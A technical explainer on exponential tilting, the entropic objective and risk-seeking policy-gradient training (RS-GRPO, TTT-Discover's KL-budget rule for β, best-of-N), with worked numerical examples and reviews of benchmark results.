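Physicists know q_β as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability that a system at a fixed temperature is in each of its possible states. It weights each state by exp(−energy/temperature), with temperature in units of energy, so states with lower energy are more likely. The formulas match if a candidate's energy is −R, β is the inverse of temperature, and π is the distribution at infinite temperature.

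A system's *free energy* is its average energy minus temperature times entropy. Here −KL(q, π) takes the place of entropy, so J_β is the negative of the free energy, and K(β) is J_β multiplied by β. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, explain the trade-off with a single gas molecule in a box. Pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to log(1/p). They treat a decision as a similar compression, from prior habits to a narrower set of choices, and let β stand for the decision-maker's resources. A decision-maker with β at zero can only follow the prior, while one with unlimited β always chooses the best option.

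Raising β cools the distribution. Going from β = 2 to β = 8 lowers the temperature from 0.5 to 0.125, in units of reward, and concentrates the batch's weight on the candidate with reward 0.9. In physics, the limit of cooling is the ground state, the state of lowest energy. If several candidates tie for the best reward, they share the probability in this limit in proportion to π. As β approaches 0, *The Cumulant Generating Function* gives the limit as a uniform distribution, which is right for a batch with equal weights but not for a sampler that already produces some candidates more often than others.

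Cooling can't add candidates, so no value of β will produce a score of 0.95 when the batch doesn't contain one. Likewise, a candidate with zero probability under π has zero probability under every q_β. Better candidates have to come from new draws or from changes to the sampler.

This temperature is also separate from a language model's sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities of the next word regardless of reward. Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep the sampling temperature at 1 throughout and adjust only β.

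### The tilt as a destination and as a direction

Two kinds of training use these formulas, and they lead to different samplers.

Regularised training seeks a sampler q that maximises E_q(R) − KL(q, π)/β, where π is a fixed reference sampler. The solution is q_β, by the variational identity. Developers commonly train language models on human preferences in this way, to increase reward while preserving the model's existing abilities. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) writes the same objective with β multiplying the KL term, so its β is the reciprocal of the one here, and a large value keeps q close to π. Entropy-regularised training replaces the KL term with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference over all possible candidates.

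In either version, training is meant to end with the sampler matching the tilted distribution. If the four candidates were the whole space and β = 2, a perfectly trained sampler would produce the best one 48.5 per cent of the time and the others the rest of the time. This variety is useful when the reward is only roughly right or when a laboratory wants several different candidates to test.

Risk-seeking training instead maximises J_β of the sampler itself. The objective has no fixed reference, and the divergence in the variational identity is measured from the current sampler. The policy gradient uses the ratio q_β/π as its weights, so each step moves the sampler towards its own tilted version, and the next step tilts again from there. If each round moved the sampler all the way to its tilted version, the values of β would add. Four rounds at β = 2 would then match a single tilt at β = 8,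 raising the top candidate's probability to 94.1 per cent, and further rounds would push it towards 100.

Without regularisation, the end point is the same for every positive β: a sampler that always produces the best candidate, for which J_β equals r_max. β changes only how much of each step comes from the highest scores. In regularised training, β determines how concentrated the final sampler is. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use both β and a separately weighted penalty for moving away from the original model.

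### When mediocre candidates outnumber good ones

A tilted distribution can have a low mean reward even when its best candidate has far more weight than any other. A group's total probability depends on its size as well as its members' rewards, so the many mediocre candidates in a large search space can together outweigh the few best ones.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators*, Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue that generative flow networks can miss the best object when many worse ones begin the same way. These systems build an object such as a protein piece by piece, and are trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to exp(βR). When the sampler has built the best possible sequence, its chance of stopping there depends on that sequence's weight relative to the total weight of all the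 longer sequences that begin with it. With 20 amino acids and ten free positions, there are about 10¹³ such extensions. If the best sequence scores 1 and every extension scores 0.5, β must be about 60 for the sampler to stop there half the time.

A test on DNA sequences of length 8 shows the effect in a space of 65,536 sequences, small enough to compute exactly. The reward is each sequence's measured binding to human proteins that regulate genes. At β = 4, a sampler that perfectly matches exp(βR) puts most of its probability on sequences only slightly better than average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best sequence is at most exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as the worst, which is a small advantage compared with the number of other sequences.

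Jiralerspong and colleagues propose a different regulariser, *general mellowmax*. At each building step it mixes an entropy bonus with a KL divergence from a reference distribution over the next pieces, and a mixing weight η runs from 0 (entropy only) to 1 (KL divergence only). The effect is easiest to see at a step with k equally good continuations, each of value v. If ω is the inverse temperature at that step, the value of the step is

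v + (1 − η)(log k)/ω.

When η = 0, adding an option raises the value regardless of how good the option is, and this bonus accumulates at every step of a long sequence. Setting η = 1 removes the bonus because the formula then takes the logarithm of the average of the exponentials instead of their sum. The algorithm's reference distribution also favours pieces with high estimated values, which concentrates the sampler further.

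On the DNA task at the same β of 4, general mellowmax puts most of its probability on rewards above 0.8. A flow network needs β = 16 to match it, so a larger β would also have solved the problem in this small space. On three larger biological tasks, Jiralerspong and colleagues tuned each method separately, trying values of β up to 256 for the flow networks. General mellowmax roughly matched or beat them on all three. In the largest task, designing fluorescent proteins 237 amino acids long, it nearly doubled the average score of the best distinct candidates. Because β was tuned, a value that was too low can't explain that gap by itself, though results on the protein task varied widely between settings and the best ones were outliers. The scores in the larger tasks came from trained predictors, not laboratory measurements.

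Penalizing KL divergence from a good reference sampler makes mediocre candidates less likely to swamp the best one, because they then count by their total probability under that sampler rather than by their number. In risk-seeking training, the number of mediocre candidates doesn't affect the optimum, since a sampler that always produces the best sequence has the highest J_β for any positive β. Their number still affects the search, because training has little chance to reinforce the best sequence if the sampler almost never produces it.

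### Best of N reweights by rank

Best of N also turns one distribution into another. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from π scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two candidates tie, Beirami and colleagues show that best of N returns y with probability

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Best of N depends only on the order of the rewards, so it needs no reward scale, but it doesn't account for how much better the top candidate is. If a sampler produces the four candidates with equal probability, best of four draws returns the top one 68.4 per cent of the time, whether it scores 0.9 or 0.51. Tilting at β = 8 returns it 94.1 per cent of the time when it scores 0.9, but only 41.3 per cent if its score drops to 0.51, barely more often than the candidate at 0.5.

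For continuous rewards, best of N is also an exponential tilt. It multiplies a candidate's probability by N·F^(N−1), where F is the candidate's reward percentile. This factor equals N·exp((N − 1) log F), so log F takes the place of the reward and N − 1 takes the place of β.

That ratio also gives the KL divergence. The divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) log F over the selected candidates, and the average of log F for the best of N is −1/N. The result is

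log N − (N − 1)/N,

or 3.17 nats for 64 draws. Many papers used this as an exact formula for language models. Beirami and colleagues showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when every single output is so unlikely that N draws almost never repeat one. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends the upper bound to continuous outputs and to rewards that give different outputs the same score.

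The variational identity shows how much mean reward best of N loses by ignoring the size of rewards. In the four-candidate example, best of four diverges by 0.590 nats and has a mean reward of 0.766, while a tilt with the same divergence, at a β of about 4.4, has a mean of 0.784. For normal rewards, best of 64 diverges by 3.17 nats and raises the mean by 2.34 standard deviations, about 93 per cent of the 2.52 gained by a tilt with the same divergence. Mroueh proves that when the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method can raise the mean by more than σ√(2·KL), where σ now bounds the width of the tails. The same calculation lowers the earlier upper bounds on the expected best of 64 draws from 0.744 to 0.726 for sampler A and from 0.977 to 0.904 for sampler B.

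The remaining gap can become negligible for long outputs. Yang and colleagues study a model that chooses each symbol independently, with a reward that adds up over the symbols. As the sequence grows, best of N with N = exp(Δ) and the tilt with a divergence of Δ approach the same expected reward per symbol. In their example of ten-symbol sequences from a three-symbol alphabet, best of three is close to the tilt on average. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to models in which earlier symbols influence later ones, and proves that the divergence per symbol between the two distributions goes to zero.

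These theorems assume that the total reward is made up of many small contributions. A kernel's speed seldom is, since one code change can double it. Mroueh gives a bound for any bounded reward and finite N, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially with β. For rewards uniform between 0 and 1, a tilt of log 64 nats requires a β of about 174, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

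## Training a sampler to favour high rewards

To get better candidates, a search can train its sampler to raise J_β. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues derived a rule for this and built it into group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for training language models. GRPO draws a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, and sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the group average. Their version, risk-sensitive GRPO (RS-GRPO), changes only the advantage formula.

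### The gradient of the entropic objective

For a single prompt, differentiating J_β = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] gives

∇J_β = (1/β) × ∇E[exp(βR)] / E[exp(βR)].

The average E[exp(βR)] is a sum over responses y of π(y)·exp(βR(y)), and training changes only the probabilities π(y). Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y),

∇E[exp(βR)] = E[exp(βR) ∇log π(y)].

The result is a policy gradient in which each response has the weight (1/β)·exp(βR)/E[exp(βR)]. All these weights are positive. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π(y) is zero, and subtracting a constant from every weight leaves the average gradient unchanged while making it less noisy. Jiang and colleagues subtract 1/β, which gives the advantage

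A_β(y) = (1/β) × (exp(βR(y)) / E[exp(βR)] − 1).

In practice the average over the group of responses stands in for E[exp(βR)].

When β is close to zero, exp(βR) is about 1 + βR, and the ratio in the bracket is about 1 + β(R − μ), where μ is the mean reward. The advantage therefore tends to R − μ, as in GRPO. (The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Jiang and colleagues leave that step out because it biases the gradient.) Keeping one more term of the expansion gives

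A_β ≈ (R − μ) + (β/2)·[(R − μ)² − σ²].

So a small positive β raises the advantage of every candidate more than one standard deviation from the mean, including unusually bad ones.

The batch with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 has these advantages:

| Reward | β near 0 | β = 2 | β = 8 | β = 2, without 1/β | β = 8, without 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.300 | −0.261 | −0.123 | −0.522 | −0.986 |
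| 0.4 | −0.100 | −0.143 | −0.116 | −0.287 | −0.931 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.065 | −0.106 | −0.129 | −0.847 |
| 0.9 | +0.400 | +0.469 | +0.345 | +0.938 | +2.764 |

At β = 8, the three lower candidates have almost the same advantage, although one scores more than twice as much as another. A candidate needs a reward above J_β to have a positive advantage, and J_β rises from 0.5 to 0.569 and then 0.734 across the three settings. The best candidate's advantage rises and then falls. In a group of N, its exponentiated reward is at most N times the group average, so its advantage can't exceed (N − 1)/β, which is 0.375 for four candidates at β = 8.

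### Leaving out the factor 1/β

In TTT-Discover, Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the ratio minus 1 without dividing by β, as in the last two columns. With a fixed β, this has the same effect on a plain gradient step as multiplying the learning rate by β. Copying β = 8 from one method to the other without changing the learning rate therefore makes each step either eight times or one eighth the intended size.

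The undivided advantage is about β(R − μ) when β is small, so it vanishes as β goes to zero instead of turning into the ordinary advantage. It also vanishes late in a search, when all the candidates score nearly the same. If rewards differ by 0.001, the undivided advantages at β = 2 differ by about 0.002. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that a large β made training unstable early on, while a small one made the advantages vanish later, when improvements were tiny. They found no constant that worked well across tasks, so they adjust β for each starting solution.

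The factor also affects how much the reward counts relative to TTT-Discover's separate penalty for moving away from the original model. If Yuksekgonul and colleagues divided the reward part of the advantage by β and left the penalty's weight unchanged, the penalty would become β times as strong relative to the reward.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

In most mathematics training a response earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, show that the advantage then factorises exactly. If a fraction p of the group is correct, a response with reward r has the advantage

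A_β = c_β(p) × (r − p), where c_β(p) = (exp(β) − 1) / (β(1 − p + p·exp(β))).

The second factor is the ordinary GRPO advantage. The multiplier c_β(p) is the same for every response in the group, so β changes only how much weight each prompt gets relative to other prompts, not how correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt compare.

A prompt's total influence can be measured by the average size of its advantages, ignoring signs, which equals 2p(1 − p)·c_β(p). For groups of 16 responses it takes these values:

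| Correct responses | β near 0 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 0.117 | 0.268 | 0.361 | 0.233 |
| 4 of 16 | 0.375 | 0.461 | 0.349 | 0.187 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.241 | 0.125 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.117 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

Under ordinary training, a prompt solved once in 16 tries has about a quarter of the influence of one solved half the time. At β = 2 it has 70 per cent of the easier prompt's influence, and at β = 8 it has nearly twice as much as the easier prompt. Influence is greatest for prompts with a success rate of p = 1/(1 + exp(β/2)), which falls from 0.5 under ordinary training to 0.27 at β = 2, 0.12 at β = 4 and 0.018 at β = 8. Between β = 4 and β = 8, the hard prompt's influence also falls, but more slowly than that of easier prompts.

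The drawback is that training corrects occasional mistakes less strongly. When 15 of 16 responses are right, the wrong one has an advantage of −0.94 in ordinary training, −0.43 at β = 2 and −0.12 at β = 8.

### One step of training

Jiang and colleagues analyse a bandit to show how a concentrated starting policy can mislead ordinary training. The bandit has a fixed number of actions, each with a fixed reward between 0 and 1. The policy is a softmax: each action has one adjustable parameter, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. An exact gradient step adds to each parameter the product of the learning rate, the action's probability and its advantage.

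An invented example with three actions shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the actions are worth 0, 0.6 and 1, and that the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01. The mean reward is 0.544. The best action has an ordinary advantage of 0.456 and the middling one only 0.056, but after multiplying by their probabilities, the best action's parameter rises by 0.005 and the middling one's by 0.050. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the best action has become less likely. With a learning rate of 1, its probability after one step is as follows:

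| β | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action (1.000% before the step) | 0.966% | 0.986% | 1.002% | 1.039% | 1.101% | 1.046% |

Three of the paper's lemmas generalize this pattern. Lemma 2 shows that at β = 0, whenever some action's reward lies strictly between the best and the worst, an ordinary gradient step from some starting policies lowers the best action's probability. The proof puts nearly all the probability on the second-best action and keeps the best action rare enough that the second-best action's reward is still above average.

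By Lemma 3, a large enough β makes the step raise the best action's probability, whatever the policy and rewards. The proof gives a sufficient value, log(1/π*)/Δ, where π* is the best action's current probability and Δ is its lead over the second-best. Above this value, every other action has a negative advantage. The sufficient value in the example is 11.5, although any β of at least 4 works. If the best action is a solution that a language model produces once in a million tries, and its lead is 0.1, the sufficient value is 138.

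By Lemma 4, once β passes a threshold, the best action still gains, but gains less as β grows. In the example, the gain is smaller at β = 40 than at β = 16. For very large β, the best action's advantage is about (1/π* − 1)/β and every other advantage is about −1/β, so the whole step shrinks in proportion to 1/β. This slowdown comes from dividing by β at a fixed learning rate. Without the division, the gain would keep growing towards a finite limit.

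All three lemmas describe a single exact step, so Lemma 2 does not prove that ordinary training stays trapped. In the example, the middling action gains only while the worst action keeps the mean below 0.6. If the worst action becomes rare enough, the mean rises above 0.6, the middling action's advantage turns negative, and the best action starts to recover. The recovery is slow because the update to the best action is proportional to its probability, which is small.

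### The hundred-armed bandit

To see whether the trap lasts over a whole training run, Jiang and colleagues simulated a bandit with 100 actions, or arms. The rewards had two peaks, at 0.6 and 1.0, and the initial policy was sharply concentrated around the lower one. With β below 4, including 0, the policy quickly settled on the arm worth 0.6. With β at 4 or more, it reached the arm worth 1.0, though more slowly for the largest values, consistent with Lemma 4.

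The simulation used sampled gradients, with 16 draws per update and a learning rate of 0.1, so the lemmas do not strictly apply to it. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, a sampled update does not change the parameter of an arm it did not draw. The arm's probability may still drift as the other parameters change, but β does not favour it over any other undrawn arm. The policy can escape only if it draws a better arm by chance.

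A larger β can give a rare high-scoring draw more weight in training. If 15 draws score 0.6 and one scores 1.0, the high-scoring draw has an advantage of 0.375 in ordinary training, 0.74 at β = 4 and 1.12 at β = 8. A larger β can also slow the policy's return to familiar choices. If the sixteenth draw scores 0 instead, each of the 15 familiar draws has an advantage of 0.038 in ordinary training, but 0.015 at β = 4 and 0.008 at β = 8. Either effect could explain the escape, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

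Neither effect helps with a solution that the sampler never draws. With sixteen draws per update, it draws an arm with probability 0.001 in about 1.6 per cent of updates, and an arm with probability one in a million in about one update in 62,500.

One way around this is to search for the informative candidate instead of waiting for it. In *Direct Policy Gradients* (2020), Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues proposed a training rule that adds random noise to the log-probability of every possible action sequence. They choose the noise so that the sequence with the highest total is an ordinary draw from the policy. They then add ε times the reward to each total and search for the sequence that now has the highest total. The update makes the second sequence more likely and the first less likely, scaled by 1/ε. If the environment itself is not random, the second sequence is a draw from the tilted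 distribution with β = ε, so the average update is exactly the gradient of J_β. Lorberbom and colleagues therefore interpret ε as a control on risk, whereas earlier work had treated it as a numerical approximation.

Suppose only one of a million sequences earns a reward and the policy is uniform. A hundred ordinary draws have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including that sequence. If ε times the reward is log(1,000,000), or 13.8, the second sequence is the rewarded one half the time. The gain depends on finding the highest total with little computation. Lorberbom and colleagues assume a perfect search heuristic in this example, and a poor heuristic can make the exact search intractable.

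### What a small group gets wrong

Estimating E[exp(βR)] with a group average also introduces error. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this estimate is correct on average, but that its logarithm is too low on average. The logarithm is concave, so an overestimate raises it by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

The error can be large when successes are rare. If a model solves a prompt 1 per cent of the time and β = 8, the true J_β is 0.428. A group of 16 has an 85 per cent chance of containing no successes, which gives an estimate of 0, while a single success gives 0.654. The average estimate over all possible groups is 0.098, less than a quarter of the true value.

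The gradient has a related fault. Yu and colleagues caution that their exact factorisation applies to the group's advantages and does not show that the resulting gradient is unbiased. For a right-or-wrong reward, the bias can be calculated, and it changes the length of a prompt's average update but not its direction. For the prompt with a 1 per cent success rate, the exact multiplier at β = 8 is 12.1, while groups of 16 responses produce an average multiplier of about 1.7. The smallest nonzero success rate in a group of 16 is one in 16, and the multiplier at that rate is only 2.0. RS-GRPO with 16 responses therefore gives rare successes far less extra weight than J_β requires at any large β.

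Part of the shortfall arises because an exceptional candidate raises the average that divides its own weight. According to Riaz and colleagues, TTT-Discover avoids this with a leave-one-out weight, which divides each candidate's exponential by the average of the other candidates' exponentials. The numerator and denominator are then independent, so the average update has exactly the same direction as the true gradient, though it is somewhat larger because the average of 1/x is greater than 1 over the average of x.

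The drawback is that updates become noisier. At β = 8, the candidate scoring 0.9 in the batch of four has an undivided advantage of 2.8 when its own score is included in the average, and 46.8 when it is left out. One response can then determine nearly the whole update, which also reinforces accidental features of its wording or code.

Including the candidate's own score caps the advantage, before any division by β, at N − 1, which is still 63 for the groups of 64 that Yuksekgonul and colleagues use. Yu and colleagues add an explicit cap of 10, but it can never have taken effect in their experiments. They use 16 right-or-wrong responses and divide by β, so no advantage exceeds about 2.9.

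### Results on mathematics problems

Jiang and colleagues tested RS-GRPO on five language models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and two sizes of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B and 7B). Each training batch had 512 prompts with 16 responses per prompt and was split into smaller batches for the updates. They skipped prompts on which all the responses were right or all were wrong. The baseline was GRPO with otherwise identical settings.

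The six benchmarks were MATH500, with 500 problems, and five sets of 30 or 40 competition problems each (AIME 2024 and 2025, HMMT 2024 and 2025, and CMIMC 2025). The main measure was *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is thus ordinary accuracy, and pass@32 shows how many problems the model can solve if it has 32 tries. For β = 2, these are some of the averages over the six benchmarks, in per cent:

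| Model | Training problems | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepMath-103K | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepMath-103K | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-Math-17K | 24.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | math12k | 23.7 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | math12k | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

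Across all of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, pass@32 rose by about 4 percentage points on average, and pass@1 stayed level or improved. Rival methods that train directly on pass@k did about as well or better on pass@32 for the two Qwen2.5-Math models, with one exception, but had lower pass@1. Jiang and colleagues report a single score for each configuration, with no spread across repeated training runs, and on a benchmark of 30 problems, solving one more adds 3.3 points. The gains in the table are all in the same direction, which is some reassurance.

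Jiang and colleagues also compared β values of 0, 2, 4 and 8 on the two Qwen2.5-Math models. As β rose, the models solved a larger share of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward grew more slowly. Pass@32 on the test problems improved by about 5 points over ordinary training. On the 7-billion-parameter model, β = 2 also improved pass@1 by 1 to 2 points, and they recommend this value as the best compromise.

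For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8 per cent of problems were never solved under GRPO but were solved in up to 40 per cent of attempts under RS-GRPO, while 3 per cent went the other way. Another 3 per cent went from always solved to solved only most of the time, and 1 per cent did the reverse. This loss of reliability is consistent with RS-GRPO's weaker penalty for occasional mistakes on easy prompts. The trade-off is worthwhile if the user can check several answers and keep a correct one, but not if the user sees only the first answer.

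For larger numbers of attempts, Jiang and colleagues used β = 8 and up to 1,024 responses per problem. Beyond 256 attempts, GRPO did worse than the untrained base model on several models, including both Qwen2.5-Math models and Qwen3-4B, while RS-GRPO did better than the base. But on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RS-GRPO also failed to beat the base model when the number of attempts was high. With Llama, it already fell short at 32 attempts with β = 2, scoring 83.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 78.4 for GRPO and 89.6 for the base model. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the starting one and that training settled on a local optimum. RS-GRPO was meant to solve this problem, and in these cases it did so only in part.

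### Evidence from 2026

The size of the benefit depends on how much ordinary training narrows a model, and studies from 2026 disagree about that. *ReCo* (2026) also found GRPO well below the base model on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across five mathematics benchmarks. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), however, GRPO on the same model beat the base by 80.8 to 79.2 per cent at 64 attempts on MATH500, and nearly matched it at 256 attempts on AIME problems, at 32.2 per cent against 32.5. The measurements are hard to compare. At 32 attempts on MATH500, the untrained Llama model scores 73.8 per cent in that paper and 89.6 in Jiang and colleagues' table, so the evaluations themselves must differ.

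*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) repeated GRPO training with several random seeds. GRPO raised pass@8 from 80.3 per cent to between 87.4 and 92.7, depending on the training data. At 64 attempts, the trained models scored between 95.7 and 96.7 per cent and the base model scored 98.0, a difference within the margin of error. When ordinary training reduces coverage this little, a risk-seeking objective has little coverage to restore.

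Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a separate team, support the diagnosis in *RiskPO*. They argue that average-reward training concentrates on likely responses and neglects rare but informative lines of reasoning. They propose a different risk-based objective, so their work does not test the exponential one.

Yu and colleagues tested RS-GRPO on diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in several words at a time instead of writing from left to right. Their paper mainly proposes a β that varies with how much of the text is still masked, but the experiments include RS-GRPO with a constant β for comparison. On the 4-billion-parameter model SDAR-4B-Chat, the varying β beat GRPO by 8.9 and 10.0 points at 64 attempts on AIME 2024 and 2025, and it beat a constant β of 1.5 by 1.1 and 2.2 points. By subtraction, the constant β beat GRPO by about 8 points on each benchmark, and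 by roughly one point at a single attempt. Most of the improvement therefore came from risk-seeking rather than from varying β.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether larger training steps could explain the improvement. They rescaled the advantages under the varying β to match the overall size of GRPO's, and the method still beat GRPO on every benchmark at every number of attempts.

Their replication is encouraging but has several weaknesses. They chose both the training checkpoints and the values of β by looking at the evaluation results, which tends to inflate the scores of methods with more settings to choose from. Their three repeats varied only the sampling of answers, not the training. They had not kept the original run configurations, so they reconstructed the set-up partly from memory. A difference of 8 points on a 30-problem benchmark is two or three problems.

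## How the parameter is set and adjusted

RS-GRPO can use β = 2 for a whole training run partly because its rewards are always 0 or 1. In a discovery problem, the reward differences that matter shrink as the search improves. One of the TTT-Discover problems, Erdős's minimum overlap problem, asks for a construction that proves a low upper bound, and the reward is 1 divided by the bound. Yuksekgonul and colleagues lowered the best bound found by AI from 0.380924 to 0.380876, which raises the reward by only 0.00033. At β = 2, the new construction would get 1.0007 times the weight of the old one, and β would have to be about 7,000 for it to get ten times the weight.

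That value would be useless at the start of the search, when candidates differ much more. If one candidate led the rest of its batch by 0.01, its exponential at β = 7,000 would be about 10³⁰ times theirs. That candidate would determine the whole update, even if its lead came from luck. TTT-Discover therefore computes a new β for every batch.

### Solving for β on one batch

For N candidates drawn from the same starting solution, the tilted weight of candidate n is

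q_n = exp(βr_n) / (sum of exp(βr_m) over all N candidates),

and the KL divergence from equal weights is the sum of q_n log(N·q_n). The rule is to choose the β at which this divergence is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

The divergence rises with β, so the program can find β by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint of a range and keeping the half that contains the answer. For the batch with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.142 at β = 2 and 1.114 at β = 8. At the midpoint, β = 5, it is 0.699, slightly above the target, so the program keeps the lower half. At that half's midpoint, β = 3.5, the divergence is 0.405, below the target. Further halving gives β = 4.97.

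The program then computes leave-one-out advantages:

A_n = exp(β(r_n − r_max)) / (average of exp(β(r_m − r_max)) over the other candidates) − 1.

Subtracting the highest reward, r_max, doesn't change the ratio, but it keeps the exponentials from overflowing. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

| Reward | exp(β(r − 0.9)) | Weight | Average exponential of the others | Advantage |
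|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 2.5% | 0.407 | −0.92 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 6.7% | 0.389 | −0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.137 | 11.0% | 0.371 | −0.63 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 79.9% | 0.084 | +10.94 |

The top candidate's advantage is large, but well below the 46.8 it had at β = 8.

This estimator only roughly centres the advantages within each group, since the four advantages add up to 8.6 rather than to zero, although Riaz and colleagues write that it centres them. The gradient direction is also approximate. Leave-one-out weights give the exact direction on average only when β is fixed beforehand, and here β depends on every reward in the batch, including the candidate's own.

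### What a budget of ln 2 allows

Putting equal weight on m of the N candidates gives a KL divergence of ln(N/m). The divergence is therefore ln 2 for equal weight on half the batch and ln N for all the weight on one candidate. In the example, equal weight on the candidates at 0.5 and 0.9 uses the whole budget and gives a mean reward of 0.70. The tilt at β = 4.97 uses the same budget and gives a mean of 0.806.

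For normally distributed rewards, the divergence is β²σ²/2, so the rule sets β to about 1.18/σ. This puts the tilted mean 1.18 standard deviations above the sampler's mean, close to the expected best of five draws. The expected best of 64 draws is about twice as far above the mean. The rule is therefore a fairly mild form of risk-seeking, and larger groups don't make it more extreme.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues use ln 2 for every problem, and their ablations do not test other budgets. Later work kept ln 2 but used smaller groups than their 64. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from RS-GRPO, uses groups of 16 to train a small model that suggests changes, which a larger, frozen model turns into programs. Riaz and colleagues use groups of 8. *Alpha-RTL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to improve one circuit design at a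 time and uses groups of 4 in its main benchmark.

The group size affects how much one candidate can dominate. Its share is largest when all the others have equal rewards:

| Group size | Effective number of candidates | Largest possible share for one candidate | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 81% | 11.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 63% | 10.8 |
| 16 | 8 | 49% | 13.3 |
| 64 | 32 | 31% | 27.8 |

The budget limits how concentrated the weights are but not how far the model moves. TTT-Discover takes one gradient step per batch, and the step's size depends on the learning rate and on the optimiser, Adam, which rescales each step by the size of recent gradients.

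### Rescaling, outliers and failures

The KL-budget rule removes the dependence on units. If every reward is multiplied by a positive number a, the rule divides β by a, so the weights and advantages stay the same. A kernel search therefore behaves identically whether speed is measured in runs per second or runs per microsecond.

A single outlier uses up the budget quickly, which lowers β. If the top candidate in the example scored 4.9 instead of 0.9, β would fall from 4.97 to 0.56, and the candidate's share would barely change, from 79.9 to 81.0 per cent. If β stayed at 4.97, that candidate would get almost all the weight. The lower β also makes the other three candidates' shares nearly equal, at 5.7, 6.4 and 6.8 per cent.

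Failed candidates can cause a similar problem, because TTT-Discover gives a reward of 0 to any solution that fails its validity checks. Suppose 48 of 64 kernels fail, 15 equal the record with a reward of 0.500, and one beats it with 0.526. Shifting weight from the failed kernels to the working ones uses almost the whole budget, so β is only about 5.1. The record-breaking kernel gets 5.7 per cent of the weight, and each of the 15 that equal the record gets 5.0 per cent. If the 48 failures had also equalled the record, β would be about 128 and the best kernel would get 31 per cent.

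Ignoring the reward scale is a problem when the remaining differences are only measurement noise. If the rewards in the example were 0.500002, 0.500004, 0.500005 and 0.500009, β would be about 497,000 and the advantages would be the same as before, so the update would reinforce random variation in timing as strongly as a large, real improvement.

### Ties at the top

The rule also fails when at least half of the candidates tie for the highest reward. If m of N candidates tie, raising β shifts weight onto those m but keeps their weights equal, so the KL divergence approaches ln(N/m) and never exceeds it. When more than half tie, this limit is below ln 2, so no β can meet the budget. When exactly half tie, the limit equals ln 2, which no finite β reaches.

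Riaz and colleagues claim in their appendix that a unique β exists whenever the rewards in a group are not all identical, because the divergence rises continuously from 0 to ln G, where G is the group size. But the limit is ln G only if a single candidate has the highest reward. If five of eight candidates tie for the highest reward, the limit is ln(8/5), or 0.47, and no β can meet a larger budget. Riaz and colleagues are right that at most one β can meet the budget when the rewards are not all equal. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) handles a similar constraint more carefully, calling the solution unique "up to boundary cases".

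A program needs an upper limit for β. Riaz and colleagues search for β by bisecting 60 times between 0 and one million, and set all the advantages to zero if the rewards are equal. Jiang, Qu and colleagues use the upper limit when no β reaches the target, and exclude groups whose rewards are all the same. At a very large β, each of the m candidates tied for the highest reward has an advantage of (N − m)/(m − 1), and the others have −1. With five of eight tied, the advantages are +0.75 and −1, which is a sensible update. A program that set all the advantages to zero whenever the search for β failed would learn nothing from the three worse candidates.

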